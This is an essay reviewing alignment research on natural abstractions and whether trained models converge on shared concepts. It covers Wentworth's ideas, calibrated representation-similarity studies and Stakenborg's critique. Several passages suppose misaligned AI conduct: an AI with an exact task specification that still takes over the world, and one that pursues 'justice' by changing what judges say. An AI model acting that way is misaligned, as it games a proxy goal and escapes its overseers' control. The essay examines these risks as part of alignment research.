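One reader objected by comparing concepts to a colour palette. Suppose you have to send a picture of a dog using only 100 colours, and you choose the colours that lose the least detail. If the dog turns its head slightly, the best palette changes slightly too. Concepts might similarly vary slightly with a mind's values, senses and training.

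Wentworth answered with a picture of six clusters of points, in two rows of three. Different clustering methods will disagree slightly about where each cluster ends, but each will find one of a few discrete arrangements: six clusters, two rows, three columns, or one big group.

Discrete categories would make it easier to work out which one somebody means. If she points at an item in the top left cluster, she might mean that cluster, the top row, the left-hand column or everything. Asking whether an item from the top middle counts, and whether one from the bottom left does, would settle it. If the boundary could be anywhere, each answer would only narrow the range of possible boundaries. *Alignment Targets and the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* similarly argues that the closer an AI's internal concepts are to ours, the less data people need to specify a target.

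An alignment plan that relies on natural categories needs the AI to have the same candidate categories as we do. A mind that sorted the exam students by their probability of passing would find a division that a mind using log-odds would not. Exact natural latents are more reassuring. In the example with two cameras and three lamps, turning a camera made the natural latent jump from one lamp to another, with nothing in between. Continuous quantities and approximate latents don't rule out intermediate categories in this way.

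The slight differences between concepts that Wentworth allows could also matter more in a search than in a conversation. Two people whose concepts of a strawberry differ slightly will agree about nearly everything in a greengrocer's. But a powerful search for whatever best fits one person's concept may find something unfamiliar that doesn't fit the other's. Wentworth warns that aiming a superintelligent AI at nearly the right target could be disastrous. Pointing an AI roughly at a concept is therefore enough only if doing so selects exactly the right one, or if the search doesn't go far beyond familiar cases.

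### Trees and justice

The concept of a tree depends mostly on trees, but another reader of Wentworth's essay pointed out that "justice" also depends on people's social instincts, which evolved through a long series of accidents. Some concepts related to justice may be natural, such as ones from game theory, but an AI could know a great deal about the physical world without arriving at our concept of justice.

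"Harm" seems to lie somewhere between the two. A broken leg is harm by almost anyone's standards, but people disagree about insults, customers lost to a competitor, and risks that came to nothing. "What people want" is more ambiguous, because it could mean what they say they want, what they choose, or what they would choose after thinking it over. These usually coincide, so it is hard to tell from ordinary examples which of them an AI has learned. Researchers could choose from a short list of candidates, but they would have to decide which one they meant.

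Wentworth expects the things people care about, such as trees, cars and other people, to be natural abstractions, but is less certain about human values. If he is right, this would help people give an AI a task, but it wouldn't make the AI safe. He acknowledges that an AI with a perfect specification of "a strawberry on a plate" would produce one, but might still take over the world and cause smaller damage, such as knocking over vases, in the process. To rule that out, people need concepts more like "harm" than "strawberry".

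A concept that depends on human instincts can still be important for predicting the world, because people act on it. Wentworth agrees that an otherwise unnatural concept can become natural if sufficiently influential agents use it. For example, an AI that has to predict court verdicts needs something close to the judges' concept of justice. This is a good reason to expect a capable AI to represent many human concepts, including unusual ones. But it may represent justice as "what judges call just", and a search for plans that achieve justice in that sense could succeed by changing what judges say.

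Interests can also affect a mind's categories when its memory is limited. A file can be compressed without loss regardless of what it is for, but if some information has to go, the choice of what to drop depends on the file's purpose. Common photograph formats, for example, drop details that people hardly notice. If the full summary of something is too large for a mind to hold, minds with different interests may keep different parts of it.

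Wentworth has also considered whether ordinary training might be enough, since an AI might learn human values by learning to predict people well. In *Alignment By Default*, he called this plausible but gave it only about a 10% chance of producing an aligned AI.

### Do trained models converge?

The best-known evidence for convergence comes from comparing neural networks. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola proposed that networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable, even if some learn from images and others from text.

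A network turns each input into a long list of numbers at each of its layers, so we can treat inputs as points and measure the distances between them. In one of Huh and colleagues' tests, a vision model processes pictures and a language model processes their captions. For each captioned picture, researchers find the ten nearest neighbours in each model and count how many appear on both lists. If three of the ten do, the score is 0.3. More capable models tended to have higher average scores.

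*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that larger models can look more alike for two reasons other than convergence. First, some similarity measures give higher scores to models that represent inputs with longer lists of numbers, even when the numbers are random. Second, researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. If one model has 24 layers and the other has 32, that is the best of 768 comparisons, so deeper models have more chances to get a high score by luck.

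To correct for both effects, they repeatedly shuffled the captions, so that pictures and captions no longer belonged together, and repeated the whole comparison each time. Any agreement that remained was due to chance. They then took the score that only 5% of comparisons exceeded as the new zero and rescaled the rest:

calibrated score = (observed score − threshold) / (1 − threshold).

An observed score of 0.15 with a threshold of 0.03, for example, becomes 0.12. Scores below the threshold count as zero.

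They applied this to 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia and 204 pairs of vision and language models, and calculated how strongly agreement rose with the language model's ability.

| Measure | What it compares | Correlation with ability, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | similarities between all pairs of items | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | the overall shapes of the two sets of points | 0.89 | 0.39 |
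| Shared nearest neighbours | which ten items are closest | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which items are near one another, but not on the distances between them or the overall arrangement. They call this the *Aristotelian* representation hypothesis. The correlations for the global measures fell by only about half, but the plotted scores no longer rose steadily with model size.

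However, their comparison changes two things at once. The neighbour test is local and ignores the sizes of distances, while the other two measures are global and depend on them. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) separates these differences with a global measure that ignores the sizes of distances. The measure records which pairs of items single linkage joins as it merges all the items into one group. For 1,024 items there are 1,023 such links, and the score is the share of links that two models have in common.

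After the same calibration, all 204 pairs of models agreed more than chance would explain on both the local and the global measure, and agreement on both generally rose with model size. The results also held for 143 pairs of video and text models. This suggests that the overall arrangement partly converges, although the distances do not.

The new measure is still partly local. Single linkage always joins each item to its nearest neighbour at some point, so at least 512 of the 1,023 links connect nearest neighbours. This may partly explain why the two measures ranked the pairs of models so similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.968. If the items formed 20 well-separated groups, only 19 links would run between groups. Two models could then share 98% of their links but none of the links between groups, which are the ones that matter for broad categories.

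You and colleagues next weighted each shared neighbour or link by how closely the two models agreed about its length. If the lengths are a and b, after adjusting for each model's overall scale, the weight is exp(−|ln(a/b)| / τ), where a smaller τ means that disagreement reduces the weight more.

| τ | Weight if the lengths differ by 10% | Local agreement that remains | Global agreement that remains |
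|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | less than 0.0001 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

The weights guarantee some decline, and the bottom row sets a very strict standard. The advantage of larger models also shrank as the standard rose, which is more informative, because that advantage should have lasted if larger models were converging on the same distances. You and colleagues found the same pattern when they replaced straight-line distances with ones that adapt to how the points spread out locally.

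So whether models converge depends on the measure, much as which clusters there are depends on the metric. For redirecting an AI's search, the results give some support to the idea that different models have similar fine-grained concepts. They give less support to the idea that researchers could locate a concept in one model and use its exact position to find it in another. Even identical distances wouldn't guarantee identical categories, since single linkage and k-means divided the same six lizards differently.

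A score can clearly exceed chance and still be low. With 1,024 items, two unrelated models share about 1% of their ten nearest neighbours at any given pair of layers, so even a small overlap can be statistically convincing. Captioned pictures also provide a better test for concepts like "tree" than for concepts like "harm".

### Would convergence make alignment easier?

Margot Stakenborg argues in *An Ontology of Representations* that convergence among current models is real but gives little assurance about alignment. One of the examples she disputes is Wentworth's favourite, the gas. If the natural variables of a gas depend on physicists' choices, the case that less tidy concepts are natural is presumably weaker.

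Physicists often define a gas's entropy by counting the microscopic arrangements that look the same on a large scale. Because positions and speeds vary continuously, there are infinitely many arrangements, so physicists divide the possibilities into small cells and count those, which is called *coarse-graining*. The motion of the molecules doesn't determine where the cells should be. Entropy calculated from the exact probabilities, without cells, never changes, so entropy increases only in the coarser description. Stakenborg concludes that observers with different interests or instruments could choose different cells and get different "natural" variables.

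Her argument works better for entropy than for temperature. Suppose a physicist halves the size of the cells for each of N molecules. Every large-scale state then contains 2ᴺ times as many cells. Entropy is proportional to the logarithm of the number of cells, so the entropy of every state rises by the same amount. Temperature depends on how much the entropy changes when the gas gains energy, and adding the same amount to every entropy doesn't affect that change.

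The choice of which cells count as the same large-scale state matters more, because someone could track different large-scale properties. Natural latents partly avoid this choice, because temperature is what almost any two large, distant chunks of the gas share.

Stakenborg also points out that temperature has no single microscopic basis. A gas of molecules and a gas of photons both have temperatures, although they consist of different things. Wentworth can accept this, because his definition concerns what different parts of the world have in common, not what they are made of. Two objects left in contact settle at the same temperature whatever they consist of.

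She then argues that physics as a whole is a patchwork of theories for different scales, and these theories don't join up smoothly. Ray optics, for example, treats light as straight lines and predicts infinite brightness where the rays focus. Wave optics avoids the infinity, but physicists need ideas from both theories to describe the pattern of light there. An AI that learned from data at every scale might therefore end up with a similar patchwork rather than a single ontology. This counts against a single best description of everything, but it matters less for alignment, because people use such a patchwork too and an AI could share the parts we care about.

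Her strongest argument is that the training data already reflect human interests and senses. People take photographs of things they find interesting, with cameras designed around human eyes, and write about the same things in human languages. Vision and language models both learn from this material, so we should expect them to converge whether or not their concepts are objectively natural. Similar network designs may also favour similar solutions. An AI trained only on simulations of quantum physics or measurements of distant galaxies might develop concepts that don't correspond to any of ours. Adding more data sets wouldn't remove the problem, because people chose what to measure in all of them.

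A reader of *An Ontology of Representations* replied with experiments on models that learn which items tend to occur close together in a sequence. One model reached 97% accuracy by memorising its training texts, but nothing it learned carried over to new ones. A model of the same design, given too much text to memorise, reached only 43% but learned concepts that also worked on novels it had never processed. Shuffling the order of the items removed 95% of the effect. The approach also worked for gene activity, scoring 0.902 against 0.534 for ordinary similarity on a test where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect result is 1.

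The reader concluded that "just shared data" underestimates how much the structure of the world constrains what a model learns. The gene results suggest that one way of learning can find structure in two very different subjects. But Stakenborg's claim is about the concepts models learn, and a method that works on both novels and genes needn't find the same concepts in both. The memorising model also supports her view that convergence isn't automatic.

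### Categories that belong to the world and categories in common

Stakenborg's argument affects some alignment plans much more than others, because many need only categories that people and the AI share. A model that has to predict English captions, for example, must learn roughly what English speakers call a dog, whether or not "dog" is a natural kind. Researchers could then look for that concept and test whether it matches ours. One reader of *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* doubts that there is a unique set of natural concepts, but still hopes that an AI will learn enough useful concepts for ours to be among them, and few enough for people to find the right ones.

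Other plans need the world to determine the categories. Wentworth's original goal was an "abstraction thermometer", a tool that would find the natural concepts in any environment and write them in a standard form. If two such tools could reasonably give different answers, someone would have to use human judgement to choose between them, and the tool was meant to reduce the need for that judgement. If a plan assumes that an AI of any design, learning from any source, will arrive at human concepts, it also needs more than shared training data.

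Even if some categories are objectively natural, people and an AI might not share them. Some ancient cultures had no concept of zero, and a capable AI might use natural concepts that nobody has thought of yet. People and an AI could also share a category that nobody would call natural, such as "songs for a long drive".

Nearly all the evidence from trained models bears on whether categories are shared. The tests compare models that learned from human pictures, videos and text, so they can't separate the influence of the world from the influence of the people who recorded it. Most of the tests also concern recognising things rather than acting on them. An AI whose search we wanted to redirect would need to predict the effects of actions, but *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) describes the extension to models that make such predictions as largely unexplored.

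Comparisons between models also don't show directly that any of them share concepts with people. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) uses Huh and colleagues' hypothesis to predict that whatever makes models converge with one another should also make them more like human brains. There is some evidence that people share representations with one another. In a 2011 experiment by Shinkareva and colleagues, a program learned to recognise categories such as tools and dwellings from the brain activity of people reading words. For 8 of 12 participants, it could then identify the category of a picture they saw from their brain activity, without having learned from their data.

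An alignment plan for an AI trained on human data may at first need only concepts that the AI shares with people. Whether the world determines those concepts becomes important if the AI later learns mostly from its own experiments or other data that people didn't produce. If the world determines a concept such as "tree", the new data should reinforce it. But if the AI learned "harm" only because people wrote about it, the new data may give it no reason to keep using the concept as we do, and researchers would have to keep checking that it did.
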